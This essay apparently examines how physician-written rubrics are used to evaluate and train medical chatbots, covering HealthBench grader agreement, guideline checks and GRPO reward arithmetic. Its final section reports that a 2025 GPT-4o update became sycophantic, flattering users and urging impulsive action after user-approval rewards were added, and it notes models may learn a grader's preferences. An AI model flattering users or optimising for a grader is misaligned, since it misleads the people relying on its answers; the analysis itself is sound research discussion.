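Twelve clinical reviewers, five of them doctors, assessed 117 HealthBench answers with inserted errors, with two reviewers for each answer. In 80.3 per cent of the reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. Some of the less serious errors did not need to lower the score, but trivial errors are unlikely to explain most of the unchanged scores.

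A separate experiment shows why specific criteria help. Farrow and colleagues scored 490 pairs of correct and false answers to medical questions, using rubrics that varied in detail. They measured how often the correct answer scored higher, counting ties as half. On the hardest pairs, the most detailed rubrics reached 0.792. Without the criteria that checked specific facts, this fell to 0.662, and ties rose from 3.6 to 39 per cent. The correct answer won outright in about 77 per cent of the hardest pairs with those criteria and about 47 per cent without them. A model wrote these rubrics with access to reference information about the correct answers, so even the higher figure comes from favourable conditions.

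A general criterion that deducts points for any false medical statement works only if the grader already knows which statements are false. The Inspect Evals guide includes such a criterion in its sample rubric about insulin, deducting 8 points if an answer "fabricates additional clinical information". Farrow and colleagues found that with a general rubric, results varied substantially between graders of different ability, and that the gap narrowed as the rubrics became more specific. A general criterion therefore leaves the medical judgement to the automated grader, although the rubric was meant to supply a physician's judgement.

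The same sample rubric gives 7 points to an answer that "provides safety monitoring instructions". An answer that told the patient to check her blood sugar but gave a dangerous threshold for acting on it could still meet that criterion, because the wording does not require the instructions to be accurate.

Physicians can anticipate more errors if they see how models fail. PanCanBench gives its rubric writers several AI-generated answers to each question so that they can test their criteria. OpenAI turns physicians' feedback on example answers into new criteria. This should work well for mistakes that models make repeatedly, but it helps less with rare mistakes or new ones made by later models.

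Farrow and colleagues tried two further remedies. Adding criteria aimed at known types of error improved detection of those types, but someone had to specify the errors in advance. Checking an answer's claims against retrieved documents caught some errors that the rubrics had missed. Both methods also flagged original answers with no inserted error. Some of those flags may have been correct, since o3 makes its own mistakes, but a developer using either method would need a person to sort the real errors from the false alarms.

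### Correct parts and misleading emphasis

An answer can also mislead when every sentence in it is true. Suppose the parent mentions that the child is breathing fast. The model explains mucus colour, advises against the leftover antibiotics, describes several ways to relieve a blocked nose and, near the end, adds that a child who is breathing fast needs to see a doctor today. This answer meets a criterion that requires the warning, but a parent who stops reading after the advice about the nose will miss it.

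Physicians can write down part of this judgement. Zheng and colleagues gave their rubric writers 73 general criteria to draw on. One is whether an answer lists urgent warning symptoms at the beginning, and another is whether emergency advice is free of long, distracting explanations. For the child who is breathing fast, the criterion "tells the parent in the first two sentences to see a doctor today" would be easy to check and would catch the problem.

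Proportion is harder to specify. A sentence saying that antibiotics help some children with sinusitis is accurate and might deserve points, but in an answer that mostly reassures the parent about antibiotics, it could lead to the wrong decision. The sentence's effect depends on the rest of the answer, while a criterion in a sum of points always contributes the same amount. A physician could combine the conditions in one criterion, but usually has reason not to. PRBench requires each criterion to test exactly one thing, and the reviewers in *JHealthBench-L* asked for compound requirements to be split. Simple criteria are easier to grade consistently, but they describe the parts of an answer better than the relations between them.

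A list of criteria also records what an answer should include better than what it should leave out. Zheng and colleagues had physicians answer 285 cases, and other physicians judged that the answers met an average of only 10.19 of the 30 criteria. On HealthBench, according to Inspect Evals, physicians who wrote without AI scored 0.13. On HealthBench Professional, physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7 out of 100.

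These figures do not mean that physicians give bad advice. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports OpenAI's caution that doctors don't normally write chat-style replies. In the Chinese test, most of the physicians in the pool that wrote and graded answers were still in training, and the researchers had removed cases that were easy for models. Some of the missing content was probably important. But a physician might also answer the parent in three sentences after deciding that a fourth would distract from them, and a rubric with 11 or 30 criteria would penalize many of those omissions. Adjusting the score for length, as HealthBench Professional does, reduces the advantage of long answers but doesn't distinguish well-chosen omissions from careless ones.

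## How far physicians agree, and how often their criteria match the evidence

The third premise of the argument for physician review is that physicians agree about the criteria and that the criteria are correct. Agreement is easier to measure because it requires only that two physicians judge the same answer, while testing whether the criteria are correct requires a standard other than physicians' opinions.

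### When two physicians grade the same answer

To check HealthBench's automated grader, OpenAI had physicians grade models' answers against the 34 consensus criteria and published the results. Satya Borgohain and Roy Mariathas analysed them in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. The data contain 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. In each case, physicians judged whether one answer met one criterion. Most cases (94.1 per cent) had exactly two graders. Physicians disagreed in 22.5 per cent of all cases.

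The physicians marked the criterion as met 77 per cent of the time. Two people marking "met" at random at that rate would disagree in about 35 per cent of cases (2 × 0.77 × 0.23). The physicians disagreed about two-thirds as often, which corresponds to a kappa a little under 0.4. That is close to the agreement between physicians whom Lyu and colleagues asked to choose the better of two answers. Breaking an answer into criteria did not noticeably increase agreement, although the two tasks are too different for a strict comparison.

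These data cover only the consensus criteria. Physicians might agree more often on whether an answer meets a criterion written for a single conversation, since "advises against using the leftover antibiotics" leaves less room for interpretation than a general criterion about seeking context. But such agreement would not show that a second physician would have included the same criterion.

### Where the disagreement comes from

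Borgohain and Mariathas tested whether some physicians were stricter than others. They coded each mark as 1 for met or 0 for not met and split the variance of the marks into three parts. Differences between physicians in how often they marked "met" accounted for 2.4 per cent, and differences between criteria, some of which are harder to meet, accounted for 15.8 per cent. The remaining 81.8 per cent was residual variance, which neither factor explained.

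Differences in how strictly physicians grade account for only a small part of their disagreement. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. A few badly written criteria aren't the main cause either. The criterion being judged affects whether an answer passes, but it explained only 3.6 to 6.9 per cent of the variation in whether physicians disagreed.

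Borgohain and Mariathas overstate the noise in physicians' judgement by attributing the residual to it. Their model has no term for the individual answer, so the residual also includes differences between answers that the physicians agreed on, as when both pass a good answer and both fail a bad one. The disagreement rate can be used to roughly separate the two. The variance within a case is half the rate at which pairs of physicians disagree, or about 0.11, while the total variance of the marks is 0.18. Disagreement about the same answer therefore makes up about 60 per cent of the total variance. Agreed differences between answers account for a little over 20 percentage points of the residual.

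Part of that 60 per cent may come from physicians who would grade the same case differently on another day. No physician graded the same case twice, so the HealthBench data cannot show how large this part is. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked again at breast biopsies with atypia, a borderline abnormality, and repeated their earlier diagnosis only 53 per cent of the time.

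Disagreement also varied by theme. It was highest for context seeking, at 30.0 per cent, followed by emergency referrals at 25.8 per cent, and lowest for hedging, at 19.2 per cent. For the parent's question, context seeking would include asking how the child is breathing, and hedging would include admitting what a written message can't show. Disagreement about emergency referrals matters most for safety, and two physicians disagreed in about one case in four even when they used a criterion that physicians had validated together.

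Physicians had separately labelled 711 conversations as having no uncertainty, only uncertainty that medicine has not resolved, or uncertainty that more information or clearer wording would remove. Graders disagreed in 13.2 per cent of cases with no uncertainty, 13.4 per cent with only unresolved medical questions, and 28.0 per cent with missing or ambiguous information. The odds of disagreement, meaning the chance of disagreeing divided by the chance of agreeing, were 2.55 times as high with missing or ambiguous information as with no uncertainty. Unresolved medical questions made no detectable difference.

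The parent with the leftover antibiotics does not mention whether the child has a fever. One physician may picture a mild cold and accept an answer that only offers reassurance, while another may picture a feverish child and expect the answer to include a question about fever. When the medical evidence is unsettled, both can recognise this and check that the answer makes it clear. They might still treat the patient differently, because they were judging only whether an answer met a criterion.

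Benchmark designers could add the missing details to conversations, or state in the criterion what the grader should assume. The gain would probably be modest, because the labels explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in disagreement, and conversations with missing information may also have had criteria that were harder to grade. Completing every conversation would make the test less realistic, since parents leave things out.

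### Agreement depends on the question

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians agreed much more about whether models' answers were correct than about how difficult the questions were. They all judged answers to the same 200 questions, and pairs of physicians agreed on correctness 84 per cent of the time on average, with a kappa of 0.61. For difficulty, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.208.

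In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), agreement between physicians ranged from 67 per cent on one set of diagnostic cases to 92 per cent on another set, drawn from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Hisada and colleagues found that two physicians using the Japanese version of HealthBench agreed on 75.6 per cent of 911 decisions about whether an answer met a criterion (kappa = 0.51).

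Physicians and other clinicians seem to agree least about how serious an error is. Farrow and colleagues inserted an error into each of 117 answers and had two clinical reviewers judge each answer. The pairs agreed on 81 answers (69.2 per cent). But reviewers said in 80.3 per cent of reviews that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment, and two people who said so that often at random would agree 68.4 per cent of the time. If the agreement figure refers to that yes-or-no judgement, the pairs did barely better than chance. The reviewers as a group can still be right that most of the errors mattered, but one reviewer's opinion of one error is weak evidence. A physician writing a rubric relies on this kind of opinion to decide how many points to deduct for an error.

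High agreement can also be misleading. Hisada and colleagues had two physicians review each adapted criterion for problems, and the pairs agreed on 93.7 per cent of the criteria. Almost all of this agreement came from the 93.6 per cent that both physicians approved without changes. At least one physician flagged each of the other 65 criteria, but the percentages imply that both gave the same flag to only about one of them. Some pairs may have flagged the same criterion but disagreed about how large a correction it needed. Even so, the second reviewer mostly found different faults. This is a good reason to have a second reviewer, but it doesn't show how many more faults a third would find.

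### How well the automated grader matches physicians

Borgohain and Mariathas report that GPT-4.1, the automated grader, matched the physicians' marks with a macro F1 of 0.709. F1 combines two proportions. For the mark "not met", precision is the share of the grader's "not met" decisions that match the physician's, and recall is the share of the physician's "not met" decisions that the grader also makes. Their harmonic mean is

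F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

*Does the Citation Matter?* explains that macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". This gives the two marks equal weight, even though one is more common. A grader that marked every criterion as met would match 77 per cent of the physicians' marks, but its macro F1 would be only about 0.44 because it would score 0 on "not met".

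Physicians score between 0.57 and 0.73 against one another, depending on the theme, so GPT-4.1 agrees with a physician about as well as another physician does. OpenAI treats this as a sign that GPT-4.1 can stand in for physicians as a grader. The comparison is a reasonable test of whether GPT-4.1 applies the criteria as physicians would, but it does not show that the model's or the physicians' judgments are correct.

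Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, show that the gap can be wide. They used the 5,105 HealthBench cases in which two physicians and GPT-4.1 judged whether an answer was factually accurate.

| Physicians' marks | GPT-4.1: accurate | GPT-4.1: not accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Both accurate | 3,175 | 221 |
| One of each | 1,050 | 208 |
| Both not accurate | 246 | 205 |

All three raters agreed in 66.2 per cent of cases. Nobody checked the answers against an outside source, so the correct labels for the remaining cases are unknown. If GPT-4.1 were always right, the physicians would be 78.5 per cent accurate. If it were wrong whenever the three were not unanimous, it would be 66.2 per cent accurate and the physicians about 88 per cent. Both scenarios fit the agreement figures, though neither is likely, and all three raters could also be wrong together.

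The physicians also often disagreed about facts. When one marked an answer as inaccurate, the other did so only 42 per cent of the time. Some of these disagreements may concern trivial slips or a phrase that one physician read more strictly. In others, one physician probably knew something the other did not, and a second opinion would outvote or cancel the correct one.

GPT-4.1 passed the answer in 246 of the 451 cases where both physicians found it inaccurate. Yet its macro F1 on these cases works out at about 0.62, against 0.63 between the physicians. A grader can therefore agree with physicians about as well as they agree with each other while missing more than half of the answers that both physicians found inaccurate.

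Good agreement on one task also does not guarantee good agreement on another. No model in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* matched physicians' agreement on all five tasks without further adaptation. On the diagnostic cases where physicians agreed 67 per cent of the time, Gemini reached 68 per cent, while Claude and GPT-5 reached 28 to 30 per cent.

### Checking the criteria against guidelines

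Clinical guidelines offer a standard from outside the panel of physicians who wrote the rubrics. Professional societies and health authorities write these guidelines after reviewing the research, to recommend how to diagnose and treat a condition. Kaul and Khurshid compared HealthBench Professional's 1,135 criteria with guidelines and similar authoritative documents.

They set aside 150 criteria that were not clinical, such as those about formatting. Of the other 985, they classified 881, or 89 per cent, as supported by a passage in a guideline. The relevant guideline did not address 67 criteria and contradicted 28. For the remaining 9, the guideline's writers acknowledged a lack of evidence or consensus.

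A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, did most of the checking. Kaul and Khurshid verified the 150 exclusions by hand and inspected the other results. Assuming an error rate of at most 3 per cent, they lowered their estimate of supported criteria to 86 per cent. An error rate of 3 per cent would have little effect on the number of supported criteria, but it amounts to about 30 mistakes, more than the 28 criteria in the contradicted group, so the true number of contradictions could be far from 28. A model looking for support may also accept a passage on the right topic but about a different kind of patient.

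A criterion that contradicts a guideline isn't necessarily false, since the physicians may have known of newer research. If several physicians wrote a criterion and a guideline supports it, it could still be wrong, but it is much less likely to be one person's misconception. On this evidence, most of the clinical criteria in HealthBench Professional are sound.

The check did not cover the 48,562 criteria in the original HealthBench, most of which received less review than those in HealthBench Professional. It also covered only the criteria physicians wrote, and a rubric can omit the most important recommendation in the guideline even if all its criteria are supported.

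Kaul and Khurshid draw a less favourable conclusion from the same result. Large studies estimate that doctors follow guidelines only about 55 to 60 per cent of the time in practice, so the physicians who wrote the criteria may have relied on guidelines rather than their own experience. The two percentages measure different things, since one is a share of criteria and the other a share of care. Still, physicians who write criteria can look up a recommendation, while those in a clinic often act from memory, with little time and a patient who may not want the recommended treatment. Looking up recommendations mostly helps truthfulness, but it becomes a weakness when the patient's circumstances call for something the guideline does not cover.

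### Building criteria from guidelines

If physicians mostly write what guidelines already recommend, developers could start from the guidelines. In *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025) argue that HealthBench's reliance on expert opinion risks turning regional bias and individual doctors' habits into a standard. They propose linking each criterion to a specific guideline version and giving more weight to criteria with stronger evidence, as rated by GRADE, a system for assessing how certain a body of research is.

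If each criterion had to cite evidence, a physician who believed that green mucus showed a bacterial infection would have trouble finding a source to support a criterion based on that belief. When a guideline changed, the developer could also find every criterion that relied on the old version. HealthBench's criteria have no such citations, so a reader cannot tell which ones rest on trials and which on a single doctor's opinion.

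*GAPS* tries this approach for lung cancer. It starts with one American guideline on the most common type of the disease, then adds the papers the guideline cites and two further layers of references. A software agent breaks each question into the patients, the treatment, the alternative and the outcome. It searches guidelines first, then systematic reviews, randomised trials and weaker studies. It uses this evidence to write criteria, with citations, for what an answer must, should or could usefully contain, and for errors of increasing severity. A critical error reduces the whole score to zero. The published set has 92 questions and 1,691 criteria.

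The automated judgements matched those of five senior experts 90 per cent of the time (kappa 0.77). This supports the grading, but it again shows only agreement with experts and does not independently test whether the agent understood the evidence. The researchers say that human checking remains essential.

Guidelines also cover only some of the questions people ask. *GAPS* discarded patient scenarios for which its collection held no adequate evidence. Only 7 of its 92 questions concern cases where evidence is partial or conflicting, such as how to manage a suspicious lung nodule during pregnancy. A test built this way works best where guidelines are clear, and physicians' opinions are most needed for the questions it leaves out.

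Guidelines can be out of date even on questions they cover, because they can take years to write and committees revise them infrequently. Guidelines may also conflict with each other, so someone has to choose between them. Experts write them by consensus, so using them still means relying on expert opinion, but from a committee rather than one physician. The committee has reviewed the research and usually stated its reasons.

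Kaul and Khurshid give an example of what standard recommendations can miss. An 87-year-old woman with heart failure was taking diltiazem, a heart drug that can cause swelling, and furosemide, which removes fluid, for her swollen feet. The furosemide was worsening her low potassium. Her physician recognised the chain of side effects, stopped the diltiazem and reduced the furosemide. OpenEvidence, an AI service for clinicians that cites medical literature, recommended more furosemide and described its plan as guideline-directed. A criterion based on the usual advice for fluid overload could have rewarded that answer.

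Kaul and Khurshid chose this single case to make their point, and the software may be partly at fault. ChatGPT for Clinicians, which also drew on guidelines, advised stopping or tapering the diltiazem because the drug can worsen this kind of heart failure, but it missed the link between the diltiazem and the swelling. Published recommendations can lead to part of the right answer without the reasoning that connects one patient's symptoms.

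Combining the two methods seems better than using either alone. Physicians could write the criteria and attach a source to each clinical criterion, and reviewers could concentrate on the clinical criteria that lack support. In HealthBench Professional, they would concentrate on 104 criteria, about one in ten of the clinical ones. Mutisya and colleagues also let context override a guideline, and physicians would need that option for cases like the woman with heart failure. Choosing which country's guidelines to use is a separate difficulty.

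### Misconceptions that physicians share

Clinical experience corrects some false beliefs but can reinforce others. A physician who prescribes antibiotics to a child with green mucus usually sees the child recover, but never sees whether the child would have recovered without them. Kaul and Khurshid describe this as a general limit on what doctors can learn from their own patients. Trials overcome it by comparing similar patients who receive different treatments, and researchers have used such comparisons to test whether mucus colour predicted a benefit from antibiotics.

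The earlier evidence from Pittsburgh indicated that the belief about mucus colour is common among doctors. The low rate at which doctors follow guidelines also suggests gaps in their knowledge, though it does not measure them. Kaul and Khurshid attribute some of this low rate to outdated training, but a doctor may also have a good reason to depart from a guideline. Kaul and Khurshid cite research suggesting that physicians follow guidelines less when treating their own relatives, whose circumstances they know well.

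Surveys that ask physicians about doubtful beliefs are often too small or selective to show reliably how many hold them. *Investigating Medical Ideas Transmitted Across Traditional Education* included only 21 physicians and 11 medical residents from one American centre, and focused on areas where new evidence challenges established teaching. *Predictors of Risk Perception Among General Practitioners and Paediatricians*, on the possible health effects of electromagnetic fields, had a response rate of 6 per cent, and doctors with strong views may have been more likely to reply.

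People can still believe a popular myth after medical training and work in emergency care, especially when it comes with a plausible explanation. *Are Baby Rattlesnakes More Dangerous than Adults?* surveyed 75 firefighters, emergency technicians, paramedics and nurses in southern California and found that 73.3 per cent believed the myth that young rattlesnakes are more dangerous than adults. Most of the believers also knew a popular explanation for it. None of the participants were physicians, so the percentage does not apply to people who write rubrics.

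Adding physicians to a panel helps only if most physicians are right. If 20 per cent of physicians held a misconception, a majority of three randomly chosen physicians would share it about 10 per cent of the time, so voting would halve the risk compared with asking one physician. If 60 per cent held it, a majority would share it about 65 per cent of the time, and voting would make the error slightly more likely. Close agreement would then give the developer unwarranted confidence.

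Raters' knowledge limits how truthful a model can become, so using physicians instead of lay raters raises that limit but does not remove it. The evidence supporting HealthBench Professional's criteria suggests that the limit is high for questions with good guidelines. It is probably lower where physicians share a habit that research has not tested or has contradicted.

A model can start out above that limit on some questions. It may have been trained on a report of the sinusitis trial and correctly tell the parent that mucus colour does not predict whether antibiotics will help. If the rubric gives 6 points for saying that green mucus suggests a bacterial infection, a false answer earns those points and the accurate one does not. A perfectly reliable automated grader would apply the mistake to every answer. Another physician might well approve the criterion, so someone would have to compare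 it with the trial to find the mistake.

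## How rubrics are used to train a model

A rubric changes a model only when a developer uses it in post-training, and there are two main ways to do so. In imitation, a person or another model writes answers that satisfy the rubric, and the model being trained learns to reproduce them. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained writes its own answers, and the rubric determines the reward for each one.

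The fourth premise of the argument for physician review is that training with rubrics changes how the model answers. The change must also carry over to questions without a rubric, because physicians cannot write one for everything a parent might ask.

### Copying answers that satisfy the rubric

Lyu and colleagues tried imitation in a pilot study for *ClinAlign*. They randomly split HealthBench's 5,000 conversations into 3,000 for training and 2,000 for testing. For each training conversation, they gave GPT-5.1 the rubric, a clinician's ideal answer and a model's draft, and had it write three answers intended to meet the criteria. They then used the resulting 9,000 answers to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model with 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

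The model's score on the training questions rose from 41.3 per cent to about 52 per cent, mostly during the first of two passes through the data. Its score on the held-out questions went up and down without lasting improvement. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the model memorised the rubrics without learning to answer new questions better.

The parent's question shows how this could happen. A good answer to copy would advise against using the leftover antibiotics, and training would make those words more likely after that question. But the copied text doesn't indicate which sentences met a criterion and which were padding, or that the same advice applies to another parent, whose child has an earache. The model has to work out the general rule from examples, and 3,000 questions may be too few for a model this small.

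The pilot tested only one model with one set of answers, so it does not show that imitation fails in general. A larger model might well learn the rule from more varied examples. Lyu and colleagues also did not try reinforcement learning on the same 3,000 questions, so the pilot cannot show which method uses a rubric better.

### Turning a rubric into a reward

In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues used rubrics for reinforcement learning at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers. Like Lyu's team, they used the GRPO (group relative policy optimization) algorithm.

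The model first writes several answers to one question, 8 in *ClinAlign* and 16 in *Rubrics as Rewards*. It picks its words with some randomness so that the answers differ. In the most direct version, an automated grader then checks every answer against every criterion, and a formula combines each answer's marks into a reward. The training program adjusts the model to make answers with above-average rewards within the group more likely and the others less likely, then repeats the process with new questions.

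Gunjal and colleagues word negative criteria positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation". An answer therefore earns points for each error it avoids:

reward = (points of positive criteria met + points of errors avoided) / (sum of all points, ignoring minus signs)

With the invented rubric for the parent's question, the careful answer again earns 23/27 and the warm answer 4/27.

Suppose the model writes two more answers to the same question. One is kind and explains mucus colour but never mentions the leftover antibiotics. The other is the careful answer with a kind sentence added. GRPO gives each answer an advantage, which measures how far its reward is from the group's average:

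advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The standard deviation measures how widely the rewards are spread.

| Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | 4/27 = 0.15 | −1.64 |
| Kind, explains colour, omits the leftover antibiotics | 19/27 = 0.70 | +0.09 |
| Careful | 23/27 = 0.85 | +0.55 |
| Careful, with a kind sentence | 27/27 = 1.00 | +1.01 |

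Training adjusts the model most strongly against the warm answer, because that answer's reward is furthest from the group's average. The incomplete answer's reward is slightly above average, so training makes that answer a little more likely. In a group of better answers, its advantage would be negative.

The 9/27 that a blank page earns for avoiding the error makes no difference in GRPO. For any one question, the reward is the HealthBench score times one constant (here 18/27), plus another (here 9/27). Both constants cancel when the program subtracts the average reward and divides by the standard deviation. Clipping each answer's score at zero would make a difference, because a blank page and the warm answer would then get the same reward.

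The advantage applies to the whole answer. If the answer at the bottom of the table also told the parent to double the dose of paracetamol, training would make that advice more likely along with the rest. Over many questions, a statement that no criterion covers should appear in bad answers about as often as in good ones, so training would not consistently encourage or discourage it.

Reinforcement learning also depends on what the model already writes. Suppose the model mentions fast breathing as a warning sign in 5 per cent of its answers. A group of 8 answers has a 34 per cent chance of including at least one that mentions it, and a group of 16 has a 56 per cent chance. When one does, a criterion about warning signs can raise that answer's reward. If the model never mentions fast breathing, every answer in the group fails the criterion, and the program has no example to reinforce. Imitation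 can teach the model to mention it, which is one reason to use both methods.

Gunjal and colleagues also tested a version in which the grader reads the whole rubric and gives each answer a single mark from 1 to 10. Each criterion is labelled essential, important, optional or a pitfall. This version did better overall than adding up points, but how much each criterion counts depends on the grader. A physician's view that bad advice about antibiotics matters more than kindness would affect the reward only as far as the grader followed it.

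### Whether rubrics improve the answers

In their main medical experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, another small Alibaba model, on about 20,000 questions. GPT-4o wrote the rubrics from reference answers, averaging 7.5 criteria per question, and GPT-4o-mini graded the model's answers. The researchers then tested the model on HealthBench, which uses physician-written rubrics.

The best rubric-trained model scored up to 31 per cent higher than one whose grader had marked answers from 1 to 10 without a rubric. That relative gain would raise a score of 20 to about 26. The model scored only slightly higher than one whose grader had compared each answer with a reference answer. A fixed list of generic criteria did worse than rubrics written for each question.

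No physician wrote the training rubrics in this experiment. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers in both training and testing, so part of the gain may come from the model learning what that grader scores highly.

A smaller experiment did use physicians' rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues trained the model on about 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested it on 1,000 others.

| What the training used | HealthBench score |
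|---|---|
| Expert answers to imitate | 20.4% |
| A grader's overall mark | 23.9% |
| A grader's overall mark, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model's rubrics, written without reference answers | 32.0% |
| A model's rubrics, written with reference answers | 35.9% |
| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |

Imitation did worst, which is better evidence against it than Lyu's pilot because the table also shows reinforcement learning on questions from the same test. But expert answers may be poor examples to copy for a high HealthBench score. Physicians writing without AI score low, partly because they leave out much of what the rubrics reward, and a model that copied them well would leave it out too.

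The physicians' rubrics did about as well as those a model wrote with reference answers. The difference of 1.1 points is too small to rank them. Gunjal and colleagues report scores of 35.9 and 37.2 per cent for two runs they describe in nearly the same terms, so similar runs can apparently differ by that much. Rubrics the model wrote without reference answers did somewhat worse. Expert knowledge therefore seems to help, but it can come from a good reference answer as well as from criteria that physicians write.

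Weights and deductions like those physicians set had little effect in another set of runs, which also used rubrics written by a model. Removing the pitfalls left the score at 37.2 per cent, and removing the importance labels raised it to 38.8. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that models write weak pitfalls because anticipating serious errors often takes human intuition and expertise. A physician who has seen parents use leftover antibiotics might write more useful pitfalls, but these runs did not test that.

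Lyu and colleagues came closer to isolating what physicians add. They trained the small model from their pilot by reinforcement learning on the 7,034 *ClinAlign* questions, using GPT-5.1's draft rubrics for one version and physician-corrected rubrics for another.

| Test | Before training | Draft rubrics | Corrected rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 5.2 | 21.2 | 22.9 |
| HealthBench, all questions | 40.6 | 46.9 | 51.0 |
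| Medical reasoning | 39.2 | 39.2 | 46.1 |
| Medical safety and ethics | 66.1 | 85.3 | 81.7 |
| Creative writing | 13.2 | 50.5 | 55.3 |

HealthBench Hard contains conversations that earlier models handled worst. Training on the corrected rubrics raised the model's score on it from 5.2 to 22.9 per cent, slightly above the 20.8 per cent of GPT-5.1-Instant, a much more capable model in general use. Training on the draft rubrics alone produced 16.0 of the 17.7 points gained. The corrections made more difference on HealthBench as a whole, where they added 4.1 of the 10.4 points gained. The model trained on the drafts scored higher on safety and ethics than the one trained on the corrected rubrics.

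GPT-5.1 was told which answer most of the physicians had preferred before it drafted the rubrics, so the drafts already contained some of the physicians' judgement. The table therefore shows the effect of correcting the criteria, but gives little evidence about the effect of asking physicians for their preferences. To measure that, Lyu and colleagues would have needed a third version with rubrics drafted from the original users' preferences.

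Learning one grader's habits is a less likely explanation here than in *Rubrics as Rewards*, because the training used Qwen3-32B as its grader, while HealthBench usually uses GPT-4.1. Lyu and colleagues compared the two graders on 11,446 judgements about whether an answer met a criterion, and they agreed 87.6 per cent of the time. However, this figure only measures agreement with GPT-4.1, which itself passes many answers that physicians find inaccurate.

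Training probably taught the model to include more of what the rubrics reward, but not much new medicine. The model usually stopped improving within 20 updates, which leaves little room for learning new facts. Its creative writing score also quadrupled, although the training questions were medical, so it must have picked up habits that help with many kinds of request. Lyu and colleagues say that the method mainly improves helpfulness and safety. Even after training, the model scored well below OpenAI's o3 (63.8) on medical reasoning.

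Such a change could still help the parent. If a model was trained on text about fast breathing but rarely mentions it, learning to list warning signs would make its answer safer. The results do not show that the model made fewer false statements, because *ClinAlign* reports HealthBench results only as total scores, and accuracy accounts for about a third of the criteria.

### What OpenAI and Meta disclose

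Developers of widely used chatbots say much less about their training than these researchers do. In June, OpenAI wrote that physicians' feedback becomes rubrics and other criteria that help its researchers measure answers. In July, it wrote that it uses "dedicated training" for the models behind health conversations, but again described the rubrics as a way to measure progress. When it announced its products for healthcare organisations in January, OpenAI (2026) wrote that physicians' feedback had "directly informed model training". OpenAI does not say in any of these announcements whether it uses physician-written rubrics directly as rewards.

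Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's work on health, described the process in *Universal Medical Intelligence*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Many of the physicians compare models' answers, search for failures and test new products. A smaller group of close advisers works with the researchers to turn the physicians' views into "evals and model training data". Training data could mean answers to imitate, preferences between answers, or questions with rubrics.

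Singhal also said that the health work now benefits every major stage of training for every model OpenAI ships. Mint, citing his interview with Business Insider, reports that the GPT-5 family was the company's first to receive this stronger emphasis on health throughout development. These statements show that physicians influence training, but not how or how much.

Meta reports in *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) that more than 1,000 physicians helped to "curate training data" for the model Muse Spark, with the aim of making its answers more factual and comprehensive. Curating could mean writing answers, correcting them or choosing among them. In the announcement, Meta does not say which of these the physicians did, or whether rubrics served as a reward.

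Rubrics can influence a model even when a developer uses them only for measurement. If researchers try several changes to the training and keep those that raise the HealthBench score, the rubrics affect which model people get. Rubrics have less influence this way than when used as a reward, because researchers may compare a few dozen versions, while reinforcement learning can compare thousands of answers. Even so, a later score on the same test is no longer fully independent evidence of improvement.

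Singhal said that GPT-4o scored zero on OpenAI's HealthBench Hard when the test came out, and that by early 2026 OpenAI's models had reached about 40 per cent, compared with around 20 per cent for competitors' models. One explanation is that OpenAI trains its models on what its physicians value. The small model in *ClinAlign* also passed 20 per cent after brief training on rubrics, so a large lead on this test can come from matching the style of answer it rewards, without a similar lead in medical knowledge.

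A measure from actual use relates more directly to truthfulness. In June, OpenAI reported that the share of health answers in which automated monitors flagged at least one factuality issue had fallen by 71 per cent in two months. OpenAI does not separate the effect of physicians' feedback from that of other changes to its models.

### Physicians' criteria and users' approval

A general chatbot has to handle many subjects besides health, so its training combines several rewards. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the company's reinforcement learning rewards answers for being correct, helpful and safe, for following OpenAI's written rules for model behaviour, and for being liked by users. The relative weights of these rewards shape the finished model.

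Even if physicians' rubrics are among the rewards, they have to compete with the others. Suppose a developer gives a physician's rubric the weight w and users' approval the weight 1 − w, then adds the two. Users give the warm answer 0.9 for approval and the careful answer 0.3. These numbers are invented, like the rubric. The careful answer is ahead by 19/27, or 0.70, on the rubric and behind by 0.60 on approval, so it wins only if

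0.70w > 0.60(1 − w)

which requires w to be above 0.46. A developer who gave the rubric slightly less than half the weight would still train the model to recommend the leftover antibiotics.

Approval has more influence when the rubric scores are close. The answer that is kind and explains mucus colour, but doesn't mention the leftover antibiotics, scores only 4/27 lower on the rubric than the careful one. If users also gave it 0.9 for approval, the rubric would need about 80 per cent of the weight for the careful answer to score higher overall. A mixture like this can use physicians' criteria to rule out the worst advice and still let users' preferences determine which warnings an answer leaves out.

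Much of this conflict can disappear if the model produces an answer that satisfies both groups. If a kind opening sentence raised users' approval of the careful answer to 0.7, the careful answer would beat the incomplete one with a rubric weight of just over 40 per cent. *ClinAlign* gives some reason to expect such answers, because training on its rubrics also raised the model's scores on Arena-Hard, a general test whose results closely track the votes of ordinary users in Chatbot Arena.

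In April 2025, OpenAI learned how much the balance matters when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning its answers were geared towards pleasing users even when they should not have been. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this reward and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone.

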